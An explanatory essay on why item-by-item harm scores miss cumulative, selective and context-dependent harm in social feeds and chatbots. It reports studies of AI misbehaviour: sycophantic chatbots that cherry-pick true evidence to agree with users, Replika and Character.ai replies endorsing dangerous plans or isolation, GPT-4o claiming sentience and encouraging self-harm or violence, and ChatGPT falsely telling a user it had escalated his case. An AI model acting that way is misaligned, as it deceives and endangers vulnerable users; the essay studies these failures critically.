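Some of the most relevant evidence comes from an internal Meta study of teenagers, which Reuters revealed in October 2025 in a story that Deccan Chronicle ran as *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*. During the 2023–24 school year, Meta's researchers asked 1,149 teenagers whether and how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. They then reviewed by hand a sample of what these teenagers saw on Instagram over three months, looking for posts that prominently displayed chests, buttocks or thighs, openly judged body types, or dealt with disordered eating or negative body image.

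Among the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies, these posts made up 10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. At 200 posts a day, that would be 21 such posts instead of about 7. The first group also saw more posts with mature themes, risky behaviour, cruelty or suffering, at 27% compared with 13.6%.

Instagram's rules did not ban the body-focused posts. Meta had built its existing tools to find violations of those rules, so they missed 98.5% of the "sensitive" content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. The researchers said the result was "not necessarily surprising", because Meta had only recently started work on an algorithm to detect this material.

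A better item score could help Meta find teenagers who might need help. If Meta had a classifier that recognised body-focused posts and added up the scores in each teenager's feed, the totals would on average be about three times as high for the unhappy group.

It is much less clear that removing the posts would make anyone happier. Meta's researchers wrote that they could not tell whether the posts made teenagers feel bad about themselves or teenagers who already felt that way sought them out. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, said it supports the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. Instagram may do this, but the figures would be the same if unhappy teenagers lingered over these posts and Instagram responded by showing them more, without the posts doing further harm. The survey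 asked teenagers how they felt after using Instagram, which is some evidence that the app affects them, but it relied on them to judge what made them feel bad.

Even if the posts cause the unhappiness, comparing two groups can't show how the harm grows with the number of posts seen. The twentieth body-focused post of the day might hurt more than the second, or hardly at all.

Meta told Reuters that since July 2025 it had halved the amount of age-restricted content it showed to teenagers. If it also halved the body-focused posts in every feed, they would still make up 5.25% of what the 223 teenagers saw, a larger share than the others saw before the cut.

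### A true story seen by fifty million people

For news about vaccines, we have better evidence of cause and effect. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand published a study in *Science* in 2024 that combined randomised experiments with data on what people saw on Facebook. According to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*, the first experiment showed 8,603 Americans either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. Before and after seeing the post, participants answered questions about their willingness to get vaccinated. A single piece of misinformation lowered that willingness by 1.5 percentage points on average.

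In the second experiment, 10,122 Americans went through the same procedure with 90 widely shared articles about the vaccine. Separate raters judged how surprising, plausible and familiar each headline was, which political party it favoured, and whether it suggested that the vaccine harmed people's health. Only the suggestion of a health risk consistently predicted the effect on vaccination intentions. False headlines lowered intentions more than true ones, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the implied health risk.

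The researchers then predicted the effect of 13,206 links about the vaccine that people had shared on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, and weighted each effect by the number of views. In simplified form, the average effect per user is

$$I=\frac{1}{N}\sum_j V_j\,\tau_j,$$

where $V_j$ is the number of views of link $j$, $\tau_j$ is the predicted effect of one view, and $N$ is the number of American Facebook users, about 233 million.

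Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million views, or about 0.04 per user. At 1.5 points per view, this would lower vaccination intentions by roughly 0.06 points, close to the 0.05 points in the study. Unflagged stories that implied the vaccine was dangerous lowered intentions by an estimated 2.28 points per user, 46 times as much as the flagged links did, according to the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP. One view of an unflagged story did less damage than one view of a flagged link, but the unflagged stories were viewed hundreds of millions of times. More than 50 million people saw a Chicago Tribune story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after getting vaccinated. That story had over six times as many views as all the flagged links combined.

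The flagged links made up 0.3% of all views of links about the vaccine. If Facebook had looked only at this figure, the prevalence of flagged misinformation, it would have missed about 98% of the estimated damage. Its fact-checkers were looking for falsehood, but the suggestion of danger was putting people off the vaccine. This is another case of a wrong target, and a better item score could again help, as long as the company also takes views into account.

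The study doesn't show that stories do more harm in combination, because it assumes the additivity condition without testing it. It gives each link a fixed effect per view and adds these effects up. Each volunteer saw only one post or article, and the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links come to fewer than twelve per user over three months. Most of the estimated damage came from stories that reached a huge number of people, not from showing the same person hundreds of them.

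Adding up the items' harm scores overstates the total harm if the tenth worrying story adds less than the first, as with the repeated trivia statements in Hassan and Barber's experiments. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, cites a randomised trial in which people saw five posts containing vaccine misinformation. The number who said they would "definitely" get vaccinated fell only slightly in both Britain and the United States. The statement concludes that misinformation has a small average effect on intentions.

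Allen's "back-of-the-envelope" estimate, in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), is that about 3 million more people might have got vaccinated if they had not seen the unflagged stories. But the change in people's intention to get vaccinated was measured minutes after they read a headline, and the estimate holds only if that change lasted until they could book an appointment.

A platform with the right score would still have to decide how to use it. The Tribune story was true, and a classifier that demoted everything implying a risk from vaccines would also demote the first accurate report of a real side effect. Allen, Watts and Rand acknowledge this conflict with free expression and say it has no straightforward solution.

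### How a feed fills up with one theme

People rarely see a hundred posts on the same theme by accident. To find out how it happens, researchers use automated accounts that pose as users. For *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) ran 30 new TikTok accounts for the first week of January 2026 and recorded 8,727 recommended videos. On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half for phrases such as "depression help". After that, each account scrolled through 40 videos a day.

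The accounts differed in how long they watched each video. A language model judged whether each video was about mental health. "Engaged" accounts watched mental health videos for an extra 25 seconds and skipped the rest, while "avoidant" accounts did the opposite. "Passive" accounts watched every video for six to eight seconds. None of the accounts liked a video or followed anyone.

About 45% of the videos shown to engaged accounts were about mental health, or 18 of 40 a day. The share was 11–13% for avoidant accounts, or about five videos a day, and 16–20% for passive ones. An account's first-day searches had little effect on how many mental health videos it received but affected which ones. Engaged accounts that had searched for help received more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, and those that had expressed distress received more potentially harmful ones.

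Most of the potentially harmful videos would be hard to ban. The largest categories were encouragement to self-diagnose and "toxic positivity", which roughly means insisting on cheerfulness to people in distress. Videos about suicide and self-harm were somewhat less common. A filter that caught all the suicide and self-harm videos would leave most of the potentially harmful videos in the feed.

Some of these numbers are uncertain because the labels for potentially harmful content had an F1 score of only 64.5% when checked against a human's on a sample of 100 videos. (F1 combines the share of flagged videos that belong to the category with the share of videos in the category that get flagged.) Every account also began with a search about mental health, so we can't tell how many of the videos that avoidant accounts kept seeing would have reached any new user. And since the accounts were not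 people, the audit could not measure the effects of exposure. But the difference between 18 videos a day and five is large, and it came only from which videos the accounts watched for an extra 25 seconds.

Comparing only the first and last sessions can also miss harmful exposure in between. If a feed shows a user one harmful video in each of thirty sessions, the user sees 30. If the number rises to five for the middle twenty sessions and then returns to one, the user sees 110, but the first and last sessions are unchanged. Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak (2026), in *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, therefore measured both the final state and the cumulative exposure over 30 simulated rounds of YouTube recommendations. They tested tools that users could run without YouTube's help, with 1,000 simulated accounts in each of 18 conditions. Moving harmful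 videos down the list reduced both measures. In one comparison, harmful recommendations fell by 0.9 percentage points with this change and rose by 0.6 without it. The effects were mostly on the homepage, and replacing the videos worked less consistently than demoting them. But the study counted violence, sexual material and hate speech, which a good item filter should already catch.

### Who is turning the dial?

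Two of the three TikTok auditors had earlier reached a more reassuring conclusion about YouTube. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) examined what people would have watched if they had left the choice to YouTube. They took the viewing histories of real Americans and had four bots watch the same 60 videos from one person's history. One bot then watched the person's actual next 60 videos, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations.

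On average, the bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had. The difference was largest for people who watched a lot of far-right content. When bots with a far-right history switched to moderate news, far-right videos nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos. They took longer to disappear from the homepage, especially after a longer far-right history. The researchers concluded that people's own preferences explain most of what they watch and the recommendations, if anything, have a moderating effect.

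If a teenager would have searched for the same dieting videos anyway, changing the recommendations will reduce harm less than you would estimate from the number of those videos in their feed. The TikTok audit can't show whether teenagers would have searched for them, because the researchers programmed the accounts' preferences and had no real users to compare them with.

The YouTube result also has limits. It concerns political videos watched on desktop computers, and how people approach news may be a poor guide to what they do when they are miserable. Earlier recommendations may also have helped form the preferences that the real viewers brought to the study. In any case, a person can choose every item and still be harmed, like Quinn's self-torturer, who turns the dial himself.

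A University of Bristol briefing, *Protecting adolescent mental health requires regulating algorithms, not just screen time*, reports interviews with 27 British adolescents aged 14 to 19, who showed the researchers their TikTok and Instagram feeds. Repeated exposure often mattered more to them than individual posts. Many understood how the algorithms worked but still felt they had little control. Pressing "Not interested" had limited effect, and even disagreeing with a comment could bring more similar content.

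Some of them also said that posts they at first found supportive, informative or enjoyable became a burden as they kept coming. This would be a more serious problem for item scoring than the Instagram or vaccine results, because a classifier that scores posts individually would give the same score to the first comforting video about anxiety and the fiftieth, even though the first helps and the fiftieth hurts. We can't tell from interviews with 27 people how often this happens, and people can be wrong about what affects their mood.

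### Limits on repetition

In November 2023, YouTube announced that it would limit repeated recommendations of certain videos to teenagers in the United States, and it extended the policy to other countries in 2024. The limits cover videos that compare physical features, idealise particular fitness levels or body weights, or show social aggression such as intimidation. YouTube reasoned that one such video may be innocuous but that seeing many could cause problems for some teenagers.

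A strict version of this policy would count every video on the theme equally and require the system to recommend something else once the count reached a limit. The company would not need to show that any particular video was harmful, or know exactly where the harm began. It would need to recognise the theme, though, and the TikTok audit suggests that this can be difficult. The F1 score was about 77% for deciding whether a video concerned mental health, and about 64% for telling whether it was potentially harmful or supportive. A limit on all mental health videos would avoid the harder distinction but would also take coping advice away from someone who had searched for help. A limit on recommendations also would not stop a teenager from searching for the videos.

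Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 recognises that repeatedly encountering a kind of content can cause harm. Its duties to protect children took effect in July 2025, and the regulator, Ofcom, enforces them. The Bristol researchers want Ofcom to require platforms to assess patterns of cumulative exposure as well as individual pieces of content. They also want Ofcom's codes of practice for protecting children to set explicit expectations for the design of recommendation systems, which could include limits on repeated distressing content.

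Ofcom's *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), published in October, is the first of the reports that the Act requires at least every three years. Ofcom found no significant change in the share of British children who encountered harmful content during the first nine months of the new duties, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). Ofcom plans to publish a revised Children's Register, which sets out the risks children face online, by January 2027.

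Results from China look better. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), an audit of the video apps Douyin and Kwai, tracked simulated accounts before and after a government crackdown on harmful teen content in September 2025. Exposure to harmful content fell sharply and stayed down. But this comparison used only two accounts, whereas Ofcom's figure is about real children. A crackdown on content is also a different policy from a limit on repetition.

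Ofcom's figure could also fail to show the benefits of limiting repetition, because it measures how many children encounter harmful content, not how much each child sees. If Molly Russell had saved, shared or liked 20 posts about depression, self-harm or suicide instead of 2,100, she would still have counted as a child who encountered harmful content.

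## Can one item change what another does to the person?

Items can also change one another's effects. A limit on repeated posts doesn't account for this, because it treats all the posts on a theme as interchangeable. What a feed leaves out affects what people conclude from the rest (selection). A warning on one headline can make people trust the next headline more (labelling). The same chatbot reply can help or harm depending on what came before it (sequence).

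### True reports about a coin

Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 70% of the time, and you think these are equally likely. Someone flips it twelve times, gets six heads and six tails, and tells you only about the heads. If you assume that you have heard about every flip, each head multiplies the odds of bias by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. After six reports, the odds are

$$1.4^6\approx 7.5$$

to 1, so you are 88% confident that the coin is biased. Each tail would have multiplied the odds by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If you had heard about all twelve flips, the odds would be $1.4^6\times 0.6^6\approx 0.35$ to 1, or 26%.

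A fact-checker who looked at the six reports one at a time would pass them all, because they are all true. Scoring each report for persuasiveness wouldn't reveal the problem either. Each head adds 0.34 to your confidence on a logarithmic scale, so a company could add up the reports and work out that you are now 88% confident. But if the coin had been flipped only six times and landed heads every time, you would have received the same reports, and 88% would be the right answer. Whether the reports mislead you depends on flips you never heard about, so any score based only on what you were shown would be the same in both cases.

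The harm may also come all at once. Suppose you will bet on the coin being biased once you are 80% confident. Four heads bring you to 79% and a fifth to 84%, so you bet. If you had also heard about one tail, the five heads would have brought you only to 76%, and you would have kept your money.

The Chicago Tribune's story about the doctor who died after his vaccination was true, but it was like a report of one coin flip. Newspapers don't write a story about each person who gets vaccinated and feels fine.

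### A chatbot that picks its facts to please

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when the person choosing which flips to report wants to agree with you. The simulated user follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, also used in the coin example.

In one version of their story, the user starts out 50% confident that vaccines are safe, which they are. In each round of the conversation she states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs, so if she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the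 opinion she has just stated and makes something up if it has to. The probability that any given reply is sycophantic is $\pi$. The chatbot isn't trying to convince her of anything in particular.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each rate of sycophancy, $\pi$, and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common when 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it happened in half the conversations when all of them were. A chatbot that made up claims at random, without trying to please, did less damage at every rate. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that 50–70% of leading models' replies were sycophantic.

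When the researchers stopped the chatbot from making things up by restricting it to true evidence, spirals became rarer. They still increased with $\pi$, and the increase was still significant at 10%.

We can see why from the model's own numbers. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, the chatbot can truthfully back her up if at least one of its two pieces of evidence points that way. This happens $1-0.6^2=64\%$ of the time, whereas an impartial chatbot would report such evidence 40% of the time. When she says that vaccines are safe, the sycophantic chatbot can truthfully back her up 84% of the time. If $q$ is her confidence that vaccines are dangerous and every reply is sycophantic, the average push towards the false belief in each round is proportional to

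$$q(0.64-0.36)-(1-q)(0.84-0.16)=0.96q-0.68.$$

This is negative while $q$ is below about 71%, so at first the conversation tends to lead her to the truth. Above 71%, it tends to lead her further away. Three unlucky reports in a row can take her from 50% to 77%. An impartial chatbot has no such tipping point, because the evidence she hears favours the truth by 60 to 40 whatever she says.

You can't tell that this chatbot is biased from a single message, because everything it reports is true and an impartial chatbot would sometimes have sent the same message. You can detect the bias only from its rate of agreement, which is 64% instead of the impartial chatbot's 40%.

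The researchers also tested warning the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic, so that the user estimates from its replies how sycophantic it is. This made spirals much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. From 60% upwards they declined, because heavy flattery is easy to notice. Combining the warning with the restriction to true statements did not eliminate the effect either. An informed user was more vulnerable to a chatbot that flattered with true statements than to one that made things up, probably because careful selection is harder to detect.

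Real people who suspect flattery don't always escape its effects. Chandra and colleagues mention Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. Both men eventually suspected that ChatGPT was just agreeing with them, but both continued to spiral.

The paper describes its ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well humans could resist, so if she is vulnerable, we are too. That seems too strong, because a stubborn person who gives little weight to what a chatbot tells him would be safer than she is. She also has no friends, doctors or newspapers to correct her, so the simulated rates are weak evidence of how often spirals happen in real life. But the model does show that checking each message for truth isn't enough to protect even a user who reasons without error.

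### Headlines without a warning

Platforms often respond to an item score by attaching a warning to a false story instead of removing it. But fact-checkers can't check everything, and readers may conclude that a story without a warning has passed a check.

Suppose 40 of every 100 headlines are false, and a reader believes that fact-checkers put warnings on half of the false ones. That leaves 80 headlines without a warning, of which 20 are false. Her estimate of the chance that any one of them is false drops from 40% to 25%, although the headlines themselves haven't changed. Her reasoning is sensible if she is right about how many the fact-checkers catch, but it also makes her more likely to believe the 20 false headlines they missed.

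Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Implied Truth Effect*. In their first experiment, 5,271 people recruited online judged the accuracy of true and false headlines. Some saw no warnings, and others saw warnings on some of the false headlines. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that carried them, but people who saw warnings judged the remaining headlines to be more accurate than people who saw none did. In a second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. One group also saw labels confirming that some of the true headlines were true.

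| What participants saw | Would share false headlines with a warning | Would share false headlines without one |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | – | 29.8% |
| Warnings on some false headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| Warnings, plus "true" labels on some true headlines | 13.7% | 26.9% |

If we take the second row at face value, warnings reduce the overall sharing of false headlines only when they cover more than about a third of them. At 32% coverage, the average is 0.32 × 16.1 + 0.68 × 36.2, or about 29.8%, the same as with no labels. The real break-even point is probably lower, since a missing warning shouldn't mean much to people who rarely see one. The third row suggests that labeling some stories "true" could help, because a story with no label then looks unchecked.

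Attempts to replicate the implied truth effect have had mixed results. Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, found that warnings on some headlines reduced belief in those headlines but did not change how accurate people thought the others were. However, a general warning about misleading articles made people more doubtful of true headlines too. The implied truth effect may be too small for some experiments to detect. It may also be weaker on a real feed, where people scroll past stories without being asked to judge each one.

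A company could still measure the problem, but it would need to test a labelling policy on whole feeds, because comparing the same headline with and without a warning measures only the benefit.

### The same kind words after a different message

The pair model gives two items the same score whichever comes first, but in a conversation the order can matter a lot. Replika, a companion app, wrote "I'll support you in sticking to your plan tomorrow, no matter what" to a simulated user with an eating disorder who had just announced a plan that would make the disorder worse. The same sentence would be kind to say to someone revising for an exam.

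The example comes from Juneja and Lomidze's *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026). They wrote nine characters who had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder or an eating disorder, or were incels, men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played the characters in 1,674 exchanges with Replika, across 25 risky scenarios. GPT-5 then sorted the characters' messages and Replika's replies into types and judged whether each reply was harmful, given what the character had just said.

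Replika was supportive or mirrored the user in 90.9% of its replies, and refused or set a boundary in 1.4%. Overall, 15.2% of replies were harmful, but the rate varied widely with the preceding message. When a character had just stated an intention to do something dangerous, 71.8% of the supportive replies were harmful. The figure was 22.2% after a character disclosed something risky, such as sensitive financial details, and 13.8% after one expressed a harmful belief. It was lowest after neutral or constructive messages.

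Replika handled the most obvious dangers better than some subtler ones. None of its replies were harmful in the scenario where a depressed character had active suicidal thoughts, but 46.9% were harmful in the one where the character was withdrawing from other people. Replika told that character, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." A reply like that contains nothing a filter for dangerous instructions would flag. Each scenario had only about thirty replies, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

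Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.ai, a rival app, and found a similar pattern with more harm. There, 35.7% of all replies were harmful, as were 60.3% of the supportive replies to a dangerous intention.

The harm labels may be unreliable. GPT-5 agreed with human judgements on 86.8% of the 250 exchanges that the researchers checked, but if about 15% of those exchanges were harmful, a grader that called every reply harmless would have agreed on about 85%. The characters were also simulated, so we don't know how the replies would have affected a real person.

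A classifier that reads the user's message as well as the reply could deal with much of this problem. It can catch a chatbot that sympathises with a paranoid user's belief that everyone is against him. No keyword filter would catch that, as the researchers Monperrus and Stenqvist point out in a February 2026 interview in *Psychiatric Times*, where they call such replies "relational failures, not content failures". The graders in OpenAI's safe-completion training already read both the message and the reply. Juneja and Lomidze suggest using their own classifier in training to penalise harmful replies. The order of messages becomes a structural problem only when the message that matters is further back than the classifier reads.

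### What follows what in a delusional spiral

Moore and colleagues looked for patterns over slightly longer stretches of their 19 users' chat logs, which contained 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. All the users formed some kind of bond with the chatbot and at some point treated it as sentient. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. When a user treated it as a person, it was 2.3 times more likely to claim sentience.

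After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages, once the researchers adjusted for how far into the conversation the message came. Claims of sentience and of the user's grand importance also predicted longer conversations.

The data could reflect a loop in which an affectionate user prompts the chatbot to claim feelings, and the user then stays longer and becomes more attached. Or users who were already infatuated may have written more romantic messages and stayed longer whatever the chatbot said. Moore and colleagues accept both possibilities. Their labels were also imperfect, since the language model that applied them agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time.

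The role of sequence is easier to see in individual cases. One user began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters. A line in which a character says she is alive is harmless in a story, but it means something very different to a reader who has started to wonder whether she is real. A classifier that reads only a few messages at a time may still take the line for fiction.

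Another user asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted that message into one new conversation after another. Starting a new conversation is supposed to clear the earlier context, but the pasted message carried it over, so a limit on conversation length would not have broken the sequence.

Some of the failures in the logs don't depend on how one message affects another. The researchers found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, 17% and 33.3%. Replies that encourage self-harm or violence are bad in almost any context, and a filter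 that reads a single exchange should stop them.

### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

Earlier messages can also change how the chatbot responds, because a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it eventually gives an answer that its training was meant to prevent.

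This makes it risky to judge a chatbot by its answers to isolated test questions. A model that answers every test question safely may answer the same questions differently at the end of a very long conversation. The people who have such conversations may also be the ones who most need the safeguards to work.

OpenAI has since announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send conversations that show signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering and follows safety guidelines more consistently. By October 2025, it was rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models and reminding people to take breaks in long sessions. It had also built a test from long conversations that were especially likely to go wrong, and estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable on it.

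In May 2026, OpenAI reported that it had trained ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation when interpreting a later request. In tests on long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The same update included safety summaries that carry warnings between conversations, which graders rated on average 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Users showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries, so the extra caution doesn't seem to have made ordinary conversations worse.

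These improvements are real and have some outside support. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral student at the City University of New York who co-wrote a study testing chatbots on simulated delusional conversations, told 404 Media that "genuine progress seems to have been made". He credited Anthropic and OpenAI in particular with putting real effort into the problem.

But the percentages are hard to interpret. An improvement of 50% could mean going from 60% safe responses to 90%, or from 20% to 30%. If 95% reliability means that 95% of replies are safe, someone who receives twenty replies during a crisis has a 64% chance of getting at least one that is unsafe, assuming failures are independent. OpenAI chose these test conversations because they were difficult, so failures should be rarer in ordinary use. The tests only measure whether ChatGPT gave the intended reply, so we still don't know what happened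 to the people who received such replies.

### The flags nobody added up

Item scores detected the harm in Allan Brooks's case, even though it built up over about a month and more than a million words. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, ran OpenAI's own classifiers on the transcripts. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% showed "unwavering agreement", according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. The classifiers had been public since March 2025, before Brooks's spiral in May, but OpenAI had not committed to using them in practice.

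One flagged message means very little, because chatbots agree with people all the time, often for good reason. Many flags together can mean a lot. Suppose that ordinary users get such a flag on 40% of messages (an invented figure) and users in a spiral on 85%. A single flag then makes a spiral only 0.85/0.40, or about 2.1, times as likely relative to ordinary use. But if 17 of 20 messages have flags, the odds go up by a factor of

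$$\left(\frac{0.85}{0.40}\right)^{17}\left(\frac{0.15}{0.60}\right)^{3}\approx 5{,}700.$$

Even if only one user in 10,000 is in a spiral, this would raise the probability to about 36%, which is high enough to justify a closer look. The calculation is the same as in the coin example, but here the company does the counting.

In reality the evidence would be weaker, because flags are not independent. Someone who spends an afternoon getting ChatGPT to approve a series of correct calculations might also collect 17 flags out of 20. Still, in the Brooks case, a running count of flags might have been enough to prompt someone to check, without a classifier that could understand a million words at once.

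Someone would then have had to act on it. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report itself, it told him that it had escalated the conversation and people at OpenAI would review it. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not escalate conversations. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the "severe psychological impact" on him, and the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. Fortune reported that the experience left him shaken and worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder.

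More flags would also mean more work for reviewers who may already have too much. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages. A company could respond automatically instead, for example by switching to a less agreeable model once the number of flags is high enough. OpenAI's rerouting works somewhat like this for people in acute distress. But Brooks spent much of his spiral believing he had made a great discovery, and a user delighted with a conversation may show no distress until it is over.

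## Why does the same item harm one person and not another?

Suppose someone who dislikes gyms asks a chatbot for a cheap way to lose weight. The chatbot suggests eating a little less, walking more, weighing yourself once or twice a week and measuring your waist every fortnight. Most people who ask could follow this advice safely, but weighing and measuring can trigger a relapse in a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia.

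She is one of the fictional users in *Safe for Whom?*, which tests how far a safety rating depends on who receives the advice.

### The same advice, rated twice

The researchers used a language model to turn Reddit posts into 48 questions about health and money, which they put to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented users with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. Another model, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for a particular one whose circumstances it could read. GPT-5's answers received these average ratings:

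| User | Money advice | Health advice |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 5.04 | 5.08 |
| Low vulnerability | 5.76 | 5.36 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4.90 | 4.54 |
| High vulnerability | 3.22 | 3.03 |

The other two models' answers also averaged about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. For users with few problems, the generic rating usually overstated slightly how unsafe the answers were.

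Some of the danger comes from a lack of money. In another example, a father of two who earns $18,000 a year from gig work asks whether to save or invest a small inheritance. The chatbot tells him to put all of it in a savings account while he thinks. He also owes $3,500 on credit cards. With 4% interest on savings and 20% on the debt, keeping $3,500 in the account for a year instead of paying off the cards would earn him $140 in interest but cost him $700. The researchers judge this answer a little too harshly, since its second step tells him to pay off expensive debt. But he has to read past several mentions of T-bills and money market funds to reach that step, and he may give up.

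Real users might mention their circumstances, so the researchers also added one, three or five facts about the user to each question. To choose the facts, they asked professionals which were most relevant and regular chatbot users which they would be most likely to mention. The two lists largely agreed. Adding the five most relevant facts narrowed the gap between the generic and personal ratings for highly vulnerable users from about 1.7–2.2 points to 0.7–1.4, depending on the model and topic, but didn't close it.

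That conclusion is weaker than the finding that there was a gap. Nobody checked o3's ratings against those of human experts, and its instructions allowed it to score a highly vulnerable user one point lower than the general rules suggested. This allowance could explain about half of the original gap and most or even all of the gap that remained after disclosure.

### How many teenagers feel worse?

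The users in these tests were invented, but researchers can also show real people the same posts and compare their reactions. One such experiment, cited in *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2025), found that upbeat Instagram posts had a negative effect on adolescents who tend to compare themselves with others and a positive effect on those who don't.

Most of the evidence on differing susceptibility comes from diaries instead. Each evening for 100 days, van der Wal and colleagues asked 479 Dutch teenagers how long they had spent on their three main platforms and how happy they had felt that day, from 0 to 100. In simplified form, they fitted the model

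$$y_{u,t}=a_u+\phi_u\,y_{u,t-1}+\beta_u\,x_{u,t}+\varepsilon_{u,t},$$

where $y_{u,t}$ is the happiness of teenager $u$ on day $t$, $x_{u,t}$ is the time spent on social media that day, and $\varepsilon_{u,t}$ is whatever the model leaves unexplained. The term with $y_{u,t-1}$ allows for happiness carrying over from the day before. The number of interest is $\beta_u$, which differs from person to person. After putting it on a standard scale, the researchers counted an effect below −0.05 as negative, one above 0.05 as positive, and anything in between as no effect.

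In two earlier studies, the same research group asked teenagers about their mood several times a day. *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (Beyens, 2020) reported on passive use, such as scrolling, and *Social Media Use and Adolescents’ Well-Being* covered three types of use.

| Study | Teenagers | Duration | Worse | No effect | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
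| Beyens | 63 | 1 week | 10% | 44% | 46% |
| *Social Media Use and Adolescents’ Well-Being* | 387 | 3 weeks | 28% | 45% | 26% |
| van der Wal and colleagues | 479 | 100 days | 64.3% | 24.4% | 11.3% |

The shares vary so much partly because the studies covered different platforms. In the newest study, time on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram was associated with lower happiness on average, whereas time on Snapchat made 71.5% of its users feel closer to their friends. The effects are also small. The average $\beta_u$ for happiness was −0.08, or roughly one point out of 100 for an extra hour and a half of use.

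Vuorre, Johannes and Przybylski (2025), in *Three objections to a novel paradigm in social media effects research*, argue that percentages like these are misleading. When they reanalysed the data on the 63 teenagers and accounted for the uncertainty in each person's estimate, only one teenager showed an effect clearly different from zero. The data did not show whether there was an effect for the other 62. The newest study has far more data per person but a similar problem. Its teenagers completed an average of 92 diaries each, and a correlation based on 92 diaries from one teenager alone has a standard error of about 0.1, twice the cut-off that separates "no effect" from "negative".

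Vuorre and colleagues' second criticism suggests that the original study may have understated how many teenagers felt worse. Statistical models of this kind pull each person's estimate towards the group average, so the estimates vary less than the true effects. When they corrected for this and used a slightly different cut-off, the share of teenagers with a negative effect rose from 10% to 23%, with a plausible range of 8% to 39%. People therefore probably differ, but we can't say with any confidence which of these teenagers were vulnerable.

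Vuorre and colleagues also object to calling these associations effects, because a bad day may lead someone to scroll more. The diaries are also hard to apply to item scoring because they recorded minutes of use but not which videos people saw. If two teenagers each spend an hour on TikTok and one feels worse, she may be more sensitive, or her feed may be bleaker.

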